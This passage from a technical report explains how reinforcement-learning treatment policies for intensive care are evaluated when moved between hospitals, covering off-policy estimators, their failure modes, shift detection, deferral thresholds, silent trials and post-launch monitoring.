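which is the drug's true effect, even though neither hospital recorded severity. The same calculation would fail for S and T because both treat half their patients.

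The method needs a lot of data. With about 6,700 patients at each hospital, the margin of error would still be as large as the difference in survival. The method is also sensitive to differences in other treatments. If V gave antibiotics sooner and this raised survival there by 3 percentage points, the estimated effect of the drug would be 0.15, three times the true effect.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instrumental variables with proxies, which are imperfect measurements of the unmeasured factor, and negative controls, which share the confounding but should show no effect of the treatment. The method uses these to learn cautious policies and to transfer causal effects from one setting to another. Proofs and numerical experiments support it, but they do not show whether intensive care archives contain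 suitable variables.

Randomization can create the variation that an instrument needs. In the data of Kalimouttou and colleagues, clinicians at UPMC started vasopressin at a much higher norepinephrine dose than those at UCSF, but the two health systems differ in many other ways. In VASSPR, each hospital starts with a randomly assigned vasopressin threshold and switches to the other threshold every month, so the comparison is mostly between patients at the same hospital in different months. Doctors still decide on fluids, steroids and other vasopressors, so the result will include the effects of any changes the threshold causes in those treatments.

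The trial's planners expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected. The trial also compares only two thresholds, while a learned policy may make different recommendations in hundreds of states. Researchers could still check their methods by estimating the effect of the same two thresholds from ordinary records and comparing the estimate with the trial's result.

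## Why off-policy evaluation can hide a loss of performance

Without a trial, researchers must estimate a policy's value at a new hospital from patients whose doctors were not following it. The estimate can stay high while the true value falls. In Killian and colleagues' simulated transfer, for example, weighted importance sampling (WIS) rated every learned policy above the clinicians, although every one of those policies performed worse than they did.

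### Four estimators and what they assume

Importance sampling reweights the recorded stays so that they resemble the stays the policy would have produced. The weight of stay i is a product over its steps:

ρᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the policy under test and π_b is the behavior policy. If a policy always gives a drug that clinicians gave to a quarter of similar patients, each treated patient gets a weight of 4 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. With n stays and a total discounted reward of Gᵢ for each, the ordinary and weighted estimates are:

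V_IS = (1/n) Σ ρᵢGᵢ  and  V_WIS = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ordinary importance sampling estimate is right on average when the behavior policy is known and clinicians had some chance of giving every treatment the evaluated policy would choose. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) has a small bias even then, but it usually varies much less, and it can't fall outside the range of the recorded rewards. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary estimates for a sepsis policy fell outside the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude.

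Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses no weights. It repeatedly fits a model of Q to the recorded steps, with the target

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over treatments. Q-learning would use the highest value in the next state, whereas FQE uses the value of whatever the policy would do there. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σ π(a | s₀) Q(s₀, a) over the patients' starting states. FQE doesn't need the behavior policy, but it assumes that the model can represent the true Q and that the data cover the treatments the policy would choose.

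The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the recorded outcomes, working backward from the last step of each stay:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γ V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q̂ is the model's estimate, V̂(s) is its average over the policy's treatments, and ρₜ is the ratio for that single step. The errors cancel on average if either the behavior policy or Q̂ is correct, but may not if both are wrong.

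All four estimators also assume that the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and that the recorded treatment is the one the patient received. Standard methods can give misleading results when recorded and true treatments differ, according to *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), a study motivated by MIMIC-III sepsis data. They would differ, for example, if a hospital recorded norepinephrine doses as tartrate and researchers read them as base doses.

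### Using the wrong hospital's behavior policy

Researchers who have already fitted a behavior policy at the source hospital may want to reuse it at the target hospital. In the earlier example, a drug raises survival by 5 percentage points. Suppose the records now also show which patients are severely ill, and half of them are. Doctors at target hospital T give the drug to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, and doctors at source hospital S do the reverse. Treating everyone at T would give a survival rate of 0.75, compared with 0.725 under its doctors.

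With T's own behavior policy, each treated mild patient has a weight of 1.25 and each treated severe patient a weight of 5, and WIS correctly gives 0.75. With S's behavior policy, the two weights are reversed, so mild patients dominate and the estimate rises to 0.93, which increases the policy's apparent lead over the doctors from 2.5 points to 20.

Ordinary importance sampling, which divides by the number of patients, would give 1.97, an obvious error because a survival rate can't exceed 1. WIS hides the error by dividing by the total weight instead. Checking the average weight would catch this case, since the weights average 2.1 and correct ones average about 1, but it could miss a milder one. If S treated 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones, and T did the reverse, the wrong weights would average 1.08 and WIS would still give 0.83 instead of 0.75.

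Fitting the behavior policy to local records avoids this mistake, but rare treatments remain a problem. If the true probability of a treatment is 4% and the model estimates 2%, the step gets twice the weight it should, and three such steps multiply a stay's weight by eight. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that a behavior model for MIMIC-III sepsis patients tended to make its largest errors where its probabilities were small, which is where errors affect the weights most. When they recalibrated the model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, the most extreme weights grew even larger.

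### Treatments that local clinicians never give

Suppose a policy would give 10% of patients a dose that clinicians at the target hospital never used, and give the rest familiar doses. If 50% of the first group and 90% of the second would survive, the policy's true survival rate is 86%. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives the first group zero weight because none of them received the dose the policy would choose. It averages over only the second group and estimates survival at 90%, and the estimate doesn't show that the first group was left out.

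FQE can estimate a value for the unfamiliar dose only by extrapolating from other doses or other patients. In a study by Gottesman and colleagues, extrapolation produced policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure, because nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died. A value model fitted to similar records could make the same mistake when it evaluates the policy.

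Treatments missing from the data matter only where the policy would use them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating one policy requires data on the path that policy would follow, which is less data than an algorithm needs to find the best policy. A hospital can therefore check coverage before looking at outcomes by counting how often its clinicians gave the treatment the policy recommends in each state. This count can't cover states that patients would reach only under the policy.

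### When a few patients carry the estimate

When a policy always recommends one treatment per state, importance sampling gives zero weight to any stay in which the clinician chose a different treatment even once. Suppose clinicians match the policy at 80% of steps, independently at each step. About 1.2% of 20-step stays would then match throughout (0.8²⁰), or 35 of 3,000 patients. If 80% of those 35 survive, the 95% margin of error for the survival rate is about ±13 percentage points, which is wide enough to hide a large loss of performance.

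Clinicians at a hospital with different habits will often agree with the policy less. At 70% agreement, only two or three of the 3,000 stays would match. The estimate is therefore least precise at the hospitals where practice differs most from the policy, and these hospitals most need a good test.

To measure a change in the policy's survival rate between two hospitals to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 490 patients at each hospital whose treatment matched the policy at every step. If clinicians agree with the policy at 80% of steps, each hospital would need about 43,000 stays of 20 steps, more than twice the size of either sepsis cohort in Choi and colleagues' study.

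The number of matching patients can also overstate the information in the data, because their weights differ. The effective sample size adjusts for this:

ESS = (Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of patients if all weights are the same, and falls toward 1 as one patient's weight comes to dominate. Suppose half of the 3,000 stays last five steps and half last 20, with 80% agreement at each step. About 492 short stays and 17 long ones match. Each matching long stay has a weight of 87 and each matching short one a weight of 3, so the 17 long stays carry half the total weight. The ESS is 67, although 509 patients match.

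Gottesman and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients from MIMIC-III, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero in the estimate. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole dataset. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. A policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared best under one weighted estimator, because the only patients left in the estimate had been well enough to go without them.

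In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe give an example with even fewer influential patients. They learned policies for one ventilator setting from 7,281 patients in MIMIC-IV, using 1,457 of them as a test set. For one policy with a high estimated value, two test patients had 46% and 25% of the total weight, so the ESS was at most 3.7.

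Bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the patients, made that policy look good. When Volkers and colleagues removed the two patients, the estimate became less certain and its lower bound fell. Bootstrapping only reuses patients already in the data, so it can't show how other patients given the same treatment would have fared.

They also repeated the whole procedure 40 times with new random splits of the data. The policies' estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 on the scale of −100 to +100. Nearly half of the policies failed to beat the clinicians, but the best of the 40 would have looked impressive if it had been the only one reported.

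One remedy is to keep the policy closer to what clinicians do. Volkers and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the behavior policy, which made the evaluation more reliable, but they found no policy that consistently outperformed clinicians. When they instead rewarded a high effective sample size (ESS) directly, the resulting policies had a large ESS but were no closer to clinicians' practice, so the ESS becomes less informative once an algorithm has optimized it.

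ESS has other limits. Dutta, Liu and Tang point out in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that the same weights, and therefore the same ESS, can give different margins of error if outcomes vary more at one hospital than at another. With an ESS of 35, the margin is about 13 points if 80% of patients survive but 7 points if 95% do. ESS doesn't apply to FQE, because FQE doesn't weight patients. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and using simulations to check how often the intervals contain the true value.

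Confidence intervals are also reliable only under certain conditions. *PERRY* (2025) describes a method that adds synthetic patient courses to the recorded ones. It proves that the intervals reach their stated reliability as the data grow, even if the model that generates the courses is wrong, provided that the importance-sampling correction approaches the right answer with more data. A behavior policy from the wrong hospital would violate that requirement. If a few patients dominate the estimate, the effective sample is also far smaller than the proof assumes.

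### Why agreement between estimators is weak evidence

When a report uses WIS, FQE and a doubly robust estimator, all three rely on the same patients, states and recorded treatments, so an error in any of these affects all three estimates. Similar results are therefore not three independent confirmations, though a report may present them that way.

In the original two-hospital example, where nobody recorded severity, WIS, FQE and the doubly robust estimator all overestimate survival without the drug by the same 12 percentage points. At hospital S, 82% of untreated patients survived, although the true survival rate without the drug was 70%. Because there is only one state and one decision, WIS and FQE both reduce to the average outcome of the untreated patients, which is 0.82. The doubly robust estimator starts from 0.82 and corrects for the average remaining error among the untreated patients,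 which is zero, so it also gives 0.82.

Estimators can also give very different values for the same policy. Luo and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, across ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. They included naive policies that ignored the patient's condition, which no sound evaluation should rank above clinicians. The table shows results for a reward based on an early warning score, where values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual average was −4.39.

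| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Draw treatments at their overall frequency | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Choose any treatment at random | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitate clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Never give either drug | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Always give the highest dose of both | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Under WIS, both random policies beat the clinicians and most of the learned policies. The doubly robust results are even stranger. Every policy appears far better than the clinicians, and giving every patient the highest dose of both drugs ranks second. A policy that imitates clinicians should score about the same as they do, but its score is close to theirs only under WIS (−4.22), not under the doubly robust estimator (−0.36).

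The deep Q-network scored well on both estimators, so a study that reported only those scores might have called the result robust. But its agreement with clinicians' treatments was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for CQL. With so little overlap, the data contained hardly any direct evidence of how patients would do under its policy.

The ranking also depended on the reward. With a reward based only on survival, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones. Luo and colleagues used simple linear models, which may have made the learned policies worse, but simple models would not explain why random treatment appeared to beat clinicians. Their data came from one archive, so the study shows that the estimators can fail even without a change of hospital.

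### A stroke policy whose advantage faded

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested an apparent gain with a series of checks. Rhee used records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals to learn a policy for choosing among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Even with only two decisions per patient, the effective sample size (ESS) was 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

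In FQE, the policy led the doctors by 0.0069 (P = 0.048). With an added penalty for early worsening, the lead rose to 0.0101 (P = 0.0002), or about 0.06 points on the disability scale. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After the same adjustment to the penalty for worsening, the lead was 0.0025 (P = 0.29).

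Rhee concludes that the original reward largely measured how sick patients were to begin with. But subtracting a prediction made before treatment should, in principle, lower both policies' values equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The drop suggests that FQE had not fully adjusted for the patients' initial condition, or that the new reward led to a different policy. Either would be a reason to distrust the first result, and a test on held-out patients did not reveal the problem.

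The original gain also had an E-value of 18, which would normally mean that only a very strong unrecorded factor could explain it away. Rhee calculated it from the estimate divided by its standard error, so it rises with the estimate's precision as well as the size of the effect. It isn't comparable to the much lower E-value for OVISS. The P values are also too low if they were calculated as though the 15 overlapping cross-validation runs were independent.

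Rhee found a much larger error in the common shortcut of reporting the learning algorithm's own Q-values as the policy's value. Across about 450 training runs, this gave values 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. The algorithm chose treatments for their high Q-values, so any overestimates that influenced its choices also inflated the policy's reported value.

### Changing the reward, the seed or the time step

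Researchers can learn something about a policy's reliability by varying choices that should not matter much. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, propose a version of this called cross off-policy evaluation. They learned ventilator policies from 1,118 admissions of Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands, with a reward that combined short-term changes in breathing measures and final outcomes such as death. They created six versions of the reward by weighting these two parts differently, then trained policies on one version and scored them on the others.

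Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation, and 44% of these did poorly when the reward weighting changed. A similar failure could look like a loss of performance at a new hospital if its records lack part of the original reward. However, "cross" refers to rewards here, and the study pooled data from many hospitals without testing transfer between them. All the policies were also evaluated on the same test set of about 335 admissions, and with so many candidates, some will pass both rounds by luck. Unrecorded severity would affect both rounds alike. One policy that passed was biased against one combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers found only by inspecting its recommendations.

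Lu, Shahn and colleagues, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied five choices in a sepsis model trained on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients: whether the state included past treatment, whether time was divided into one-hour or four-hour blocks, the reward, the type of network that summarized each patient's history, and the random seed. They compared the recommended doses instead of estimated values because they considered the estimators too unreliable. The recommendations were sensitive to all five choices. Some of this sensitivity makes medical sense, since past treatment affects what a patient needs now, but the random seed has no medical meaning.

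Gottesman and colleagues measured a similar effect by sorting the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point, and learning a policy each time. The other four policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments on average. So if a policy from Boston and one from Amsterdam agreed on 26% of treatments, that would not be evidence that the hospitals differ. Researchers need to know how much policies from the same hospital disagree before they attribute a difference to the change of hospital.

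### Lower mortality among patients treated as the policy advises

Instead of using these estimators, some researchers compare each patient's actual dose with the recommended one. If mortality is lowest where the two match, they take this as evidence that following the policy would save lives. Komorowski and colleagues reported this pattern for the AI Clinician in records from other hospitals.

Mortality can be lower among patients whose care matched a policy even when the policy is harmful. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no vasopressor and have a mortality of 5%. The other 200 are severely ill and receive the drug, and 40% of them die, although 80% would have died without it. A policy of never giving the drug matches the care of the 800 mildly ill patients. Mortality is therefore 5% among patients whose care matched the policy and 40% among the rest, but adopting the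 policy would raise deaths from 120 to 200.

Using real data, Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the doses patients received and the doses recommended by a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. All three curves were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

The usual dose levels make the problem worse. In Luo and colleagues' data, the median vasopressor doses in the four nonzero levels were 0.04, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.90 µg/kg/min. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation is close to zero on a chart that covers the whole range of doses. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given then mostly reflects how much the doctor gave. Doctors give more to sicker patients at nearly every hospital, so finding the same curve in a second archive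 is not evidence that the policy transfers. Adjusting for recorded severity, as OVISS did, only partly solves the problem.

### What a careful report should contain

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that begins by confirming results with FQE and goes on to coverage, confounding, a comparison with methods other than reinforcement learning, and stability across patient groups. FQE alone would not have been enough, since Rhee's own policy passed that step before its advantage faded. For a policy that moves between hospitals, a report should contain:

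- **The policy's lead over clinicians at both hospitals**, with the same outcome and length of follow-up, and a confidence interval for the change in the lead.
- **A behavior policy fitted to each hospital's own records**, with a check of its probabilities for rare treatments.
- **The share of recommendations that local clinicians seldom or never followed**, broken down by type of patient.
- **The distribution of the weights**, including the ESS, the largest single weight, the length of the stays that count most, and the result without the most influential patients.
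- **Scores for naive policies** such as random treatment and no treatment. If one of them beats the clinicians, the estimator is probably at fault.
- **The number of policies the researchers tried**, the variation between random seeds, and a final score on patients who played no part in choosing the policy.
- **The amount of unrecorded confounding that would erase the lead**, along with a review by clinicians of the cases where the policy departs most from usual care.

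Many studies would have to report that their data can't show whether the policy lost performance. A hospital could still use such a report to decide which recommendations to rule out and which to test in a trial. Gottesman and colleagues suggest focusing on small changes to existing practice, because more patients will have received the treatment the policy recommends, which makes the estimate more precise.

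## Detecting that a hospital or patient differs from the training data

Before a hospital estimates a policy's value, it can check how much its patients, records and treatments differ from the training data. The simplest checks need only the recorded variables, while others also need treatments and their results, or data from newly admitted patients.

### Comparing variables one at a time

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions as its statistic. If 40% of source patients and 55% of target patients have a lactate below 2 mmol/L, and the gap is smaller at every other lactate level, the statistic is 0.15.

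In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) applied this test to MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss archive HiRID, which together held 216,536 stays. They compared the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of 48 variables. They also calculated Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 conventionally counts as medium.

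| Pair of archives | Variables with p < 0.01 on all four summaries | Variables with a medium or large difference |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV and eICU | 29 | 7 |
| eICU and HiRID | 19 | 16 |
| MIMIC-IV and HiRID | 18 | 18 |

The two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. Sample size probably explains much of this, because HiRID is the smallest archive and large samples make tiny differences statistically significant. With 30,000 patients at each site, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.013 is enough for p < 0.01, but with 500 at each site the gap must be 0.10. A hospital should therefore look at the size of each difference as well as its p-value.

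Testing many variables also produces false alarms. With 48 independent tests at the 0.01 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 38% if nothing differs. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

Tranchellini and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy in models that predict sepsis but don't choose treatments. A convolutional network scored an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 when they moved it unchanged to another archive, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for networks trained on that archive's own data. The network trained on eICU scored 0.059 below the local network in HiRID, while the one trained on HiRID scored 0.092 below the local network in eICU. The same variables differ between the two archives whichever way a model is moved, so counting them can't show how much accuracy it will lose.

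Some differences need only a correction to the data. Band neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one archive and from 0 to 10% in the others. The researchers suspected that laboratories reported them differently. A hospital should fix such problems first and then repeat the tests.

### A classifier that tells the hospitals apart

Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how the variables combine. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, half the patients have high lactate and half have low blood pressure. At one hospital, every patient with high lactate also has low blood pressure, while at the other, no patient has both. Each variable has the same distribution at both hospitals, so separate tests would not detect the difference.

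A classifier can find such combinations. Researchers pool the records, train a model to predict which hospital each patient came from, and test it on held-out patients. If each hospital supplies half the test patients, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. With 1,000 test patients, an accuracy above about 0.53 is statistically significant. If one hospital supplies 90% of the patients, always predicting that hospital gives an accuracy of 0.9, so AUROC is a better measure when the groups are unequal in size.

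With equal groups, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

(1 + total variation distance) / 2.

If a classifier identifies which of two hospitals a patient came from with an accuracy of 0.75, the distance between the hospitals' patient distributions is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. An accuracy near 0.5 is less informative, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

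High classifier accuracy doesn't mean that the policy will fail. A classifier could separate Amsterdam from Boston by the number of heart-rate values recorded per hour, even if the patients were identical. It could separate two hospitals by patient age, even if the source data cover both age groups well and the best treatment in each state is the same. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests inspecting the patients whom the classifier most confidently assigns to the target hospital. Clinicians can then judge whether the difference matters for treatment, but the method doesn't determine whether any one patient is outside the training data.

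A model may be unsafe even when patients resemble those in its training data. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard, 2026) simulated a Boston emergency department during a disaster. The simulation drew patients from the same real records throughout and changed only arrivals, staff and equipment, or the speed of work. Models that predicted which patients would stay longer than four hours then missed more of those long stays. Comparing the patients' ages, vital signs and illnesses would have given little warning, because the change was in the hospital.

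### Predicting the next state

The target's records show what happened after each treatment that clinicians gave, so researchers can test a transition model fitted at the source. For each step they calculate

e = s′ − ŝ′(s, a),

which is the recorded next value minus the value predicted from the present state and treatment. If the model predicts without bias, these errors average zero for every treatment and type of state. For a model that sorts patients into groups, researchers would compare the predicted and actual share of patients entering each group.

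A model's average prediction error can hide errors that matter for treatment. Suppose a model predicts lactate four hours ahead. At the target hospital, lactate is 0.5 mmol/L higher than predicted in patients on a high vasopressor dose and 0.5 mmol/L lower than predicted in an equal number on no vasopressor. The average error across these patients is zero, but the model makes the high dose look too good compared with no vasopressor. Researchers should also compare errors by dose in held-out source patients, because a similar bias there would point to a poor model rather than a change of hospital.

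Zhao calls for checking transition and outcome predictions along the courses a policy would produce. Nobody appears to have published such a check for a treatment policy moved between hospitals. The closest evidence comes from general methods. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests separately for changes in the variables and changes in the outcome given the variables. In an experiment on images, its tests detected a change in the outcome given the image that older methods missed, probably because the older methods had less statistical power.

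Low statistical power would be a serious problem in hospital records. Suppose 80% of untreated patients in a given state survive, and a drug raises survival by 5 percentage points in most patients but lowers it by 60 points in a rare type that nobody records. If this type makes up 5% of patients at the source hospital and 15% at the target, the drug raises overall survival by 1.75 points at the source and lowers it by 4.75 at the target. Comparing recorded variables would not reveal this difference between the hospitals. Survival among treated patients would be 81.75% at the source and 75.25% at the target, but an 80% chance of detecting that gap requires about 620 treated patients in that state at each hospital.

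The check can also raise a false alarm, as it would for the earlier hospitals S and T, where the drug worked equally well but doctors chose different patients to treat. A failed check therefore shows that the source model doesn't describe the target's records, but researchers must still find out whether patients respond differently, receive different care or were selected differently. If clinicians at the target never gave a treatment, the check provides no information about that treatment.

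### Comparing recommendations with local practice

The hospital can next run the policy on its old records and compare the recommended treatments with those its clinicians gave. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* compared the two for fluids and vasopressors in 15,835 operations, and the overall distributions looked similar.

A policy's recommendations and doctors' treatments can have similar distributions even when they disagree for many patients. If the policy and the doctors each give a drug to 30% of patients, but with no overlap, they agree on only 40% of cases. The comparison should therefore match recommendations and treatments patient by patient, and use agreement at the source as a baseline. If agreement falls from 60% at the source to 35% at the target, clinicians may treat differently there, or the policy may be receiving faulty inputs. For example,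 agreement could fall this much at a hospital that reports norepinephrine as tartrate, even if treatment is the same.

Disagreement between a policy and doctors isn't evidence of harm, because a policy can improve care only by recommending different treatment from what doctors give. Disagreement can also come from outside the hospital. Rhee compared the stroke policy with doctors' decisions at individual hospitals, and the pattern of disagreement did not persist after patients' initial prognosis was removed from the reward. The researchers' choice of reward may therefore have produced some of the apparent differences between hospitals.

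### Unfamiliar patients

Even a hospital that closely resembles the source will admit some patients unlike any in the training data. A density estimate measures how concentrated the training data are around a new patient. Kernel density estimation places a small, smooth bump at each recorded patient and averages the bumps' heights at the new patient's position. The hospital sets a threshold, for example the density below which 5% of held-out source patients fall, and withholds recommendations for patients below it. The density estimate should include the recommended treatment as well as the patient's condition, since the policy may recommend a dose that similar patients in the training data rarely or never received.

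*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses a kernel density estimate with a threshold to detect unfamiliar cases. Tumay and colleagues argue that generative models do this more flexibly when data are sparse. Both approaches penalize low density during training, and the same estimate could also trigger a warning at the bedside.

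Density is hard to interpret with many variables. If 48 variables were independent and 90% of patients had an ordinary value on each, only 0.6% would be ordinary on all of them. A patient may also be unusual in a way that has nothing to do with the treatment, so a low density can lead the hospital to withhold good advice.

Another approach is to train several models and withhold advice when they disagree. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) separated uncertainty caused by a lack of data from uncertainty caused by chance in the patient's course. If all the models predict a 60% chance of survival, the outcome is uncertain but the models agree, whereas if their predictions range from 20% to 90%, they probably had too little relevant data. In a sepsis model adapted from the AI Clinician,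 high uncertainty from lack of data appeared only in rarely visited states. The study did not test the method at another hospital.

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested many uncertainty methods on realistic groups of patients unlike those in the training data, and almost all failed to identify these patients convincingly. Models with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement doesn't show that a patient resembles the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) recommends density estimators instead, because models that predict outcomes can be very confident where they had no training data. It also proposes testing a detector on chosen groups of unfamiliar patients before using it.

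Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, had better results with model disagreement. They used data from an infant health program with partly simulated outcomes and removed children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training set. They withheld recommendations for half of the test cases and measured the error in the estimated treatment effect for the rest. With one type of model, the error was 1.3 when they chose the withheld cases by model disagreement, and 2.3 when they chose them either at random or because their probability of treatment was close to 0 or 1.

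The probability of treatment can mislead because it ignores the number of records. A dose given to 5% of 10,000 similar patients has 500 examples, while a dose given to half of 20 patients has only 10. A rule based on probability alone would reject the first dose and accept the second.

### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold blocks more bad recommendations but also withholds more good ones. Suppose a policy raises survival by 2 percentage points in familiar patients and lowers it by 10 points in unfamiliar ones. The table shows net lives saved per 1,000 patients at two hospitals, assuming patients without a recommendation receive usual care.

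| Threshold | Familiar patients flagged | Unfamiliar patients flagged | 10% of patients unfamiliar | 40% of patients unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | −28.0 |
| Lenient | 5% | 50% | 12.1 | −8.6 |
| Strict | 30% | 80% | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Very strict | 60% | 95% | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The lenient threshold is best at the first hospital but leads to more deaths at the second. A threshold chosen at the source hospital may therefore be wrong at the target hospital, even if the detector works equally well at both. The right choice also depends on how much harm a bad recommendation does, which the hospital usually doesn't know.

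A policy that withholds more recommendations can look better on the cases where it still makes one. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) studied antibiotic prescribing and found that the algorithm's advantage over doctors on those cases grew once it left more than 40% of decisions to the doctors. The advantage across all patients is a better measure, because an algorithm that advises on very few patients can't help many.

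Developers can also build the decision to defer to clinicians into the policy. In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020), the policy departs from clinicians' practice only when a hypothesis test supports the change at a chosen level of risk. But a test on source data can support a change that would be harmful at the target hospital. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares the long-term results of deferring now with those of following the policy for another step. If the policy defers only after a patient has deteriorated, clinicians may have few good options left.

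### Silent running and the evidence ladder

In a silent trial, the policy receives live data and computes advice that the treating doctors don't see. This exposes problems that don't show up in archived data, such as laboratory results that arrive after the decision. The hospital can repeat all the earlier checks on new patients and compare each predicted next state with the patient's actual next state under usual care.

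Zhao proposes a six-rung "evidence ladder" and places this stage near the top. Evidence on a higher rung depends on evidence from the lower rungs and does not replace it.

| Rung | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical decision faithfully? | Review of states, treatments and rewards |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding and missing data |
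| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups and under shifted conditions |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in actual care? | Silent trials, then controlled use |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and repeated evaluation |

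The AI Clinician's developers planned a silent test in two British hospital groups. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes comparing the policy's advice with actual decisions while hiding the advice from doctors on duty. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty doctors reviewed the advice in batches. The next study would use the policy at the bedside in four intensive care units, with an estimated 64 participants, but the register lists it as not yet enrolling. Neither entry reports results.

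*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true at the site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) attributes the wide variation in methods to a lack of clear guidelines.

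Even a well-run silent trial of a treatment policy can't show whether the policy's advice would save lives, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome linked to the one that matters. This can reveal how a model behaves under local conditions, but the early outcome still reflects usual care.

A silent trial also can't show how doctors would use the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system's recommendations for 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best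 treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Physicians can therefore correct some bad advice, at least in an experiment.

### Monitoring after launch

Zhao recommends tracking several things after a policy is launched, including the treatments given, outcomes overall and in subgroups, the policy's uncertainty, how often clinicians override it, and data quality. A material change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the earlier system, or a new prospective evaluation.

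Monitoring deaths alone would reveal a problem too slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 20% to 22%, a hospital would need about 6,500 patients before launch and 6,500 after it. A unit that treats 500 sepsis patients a year would need 13 years after launch to reach that number, and by then a change in mortality could have many other causes. Errors in predicted next states and a rise in overrides can appear much sooner, though neither proves that patients are being harmed.

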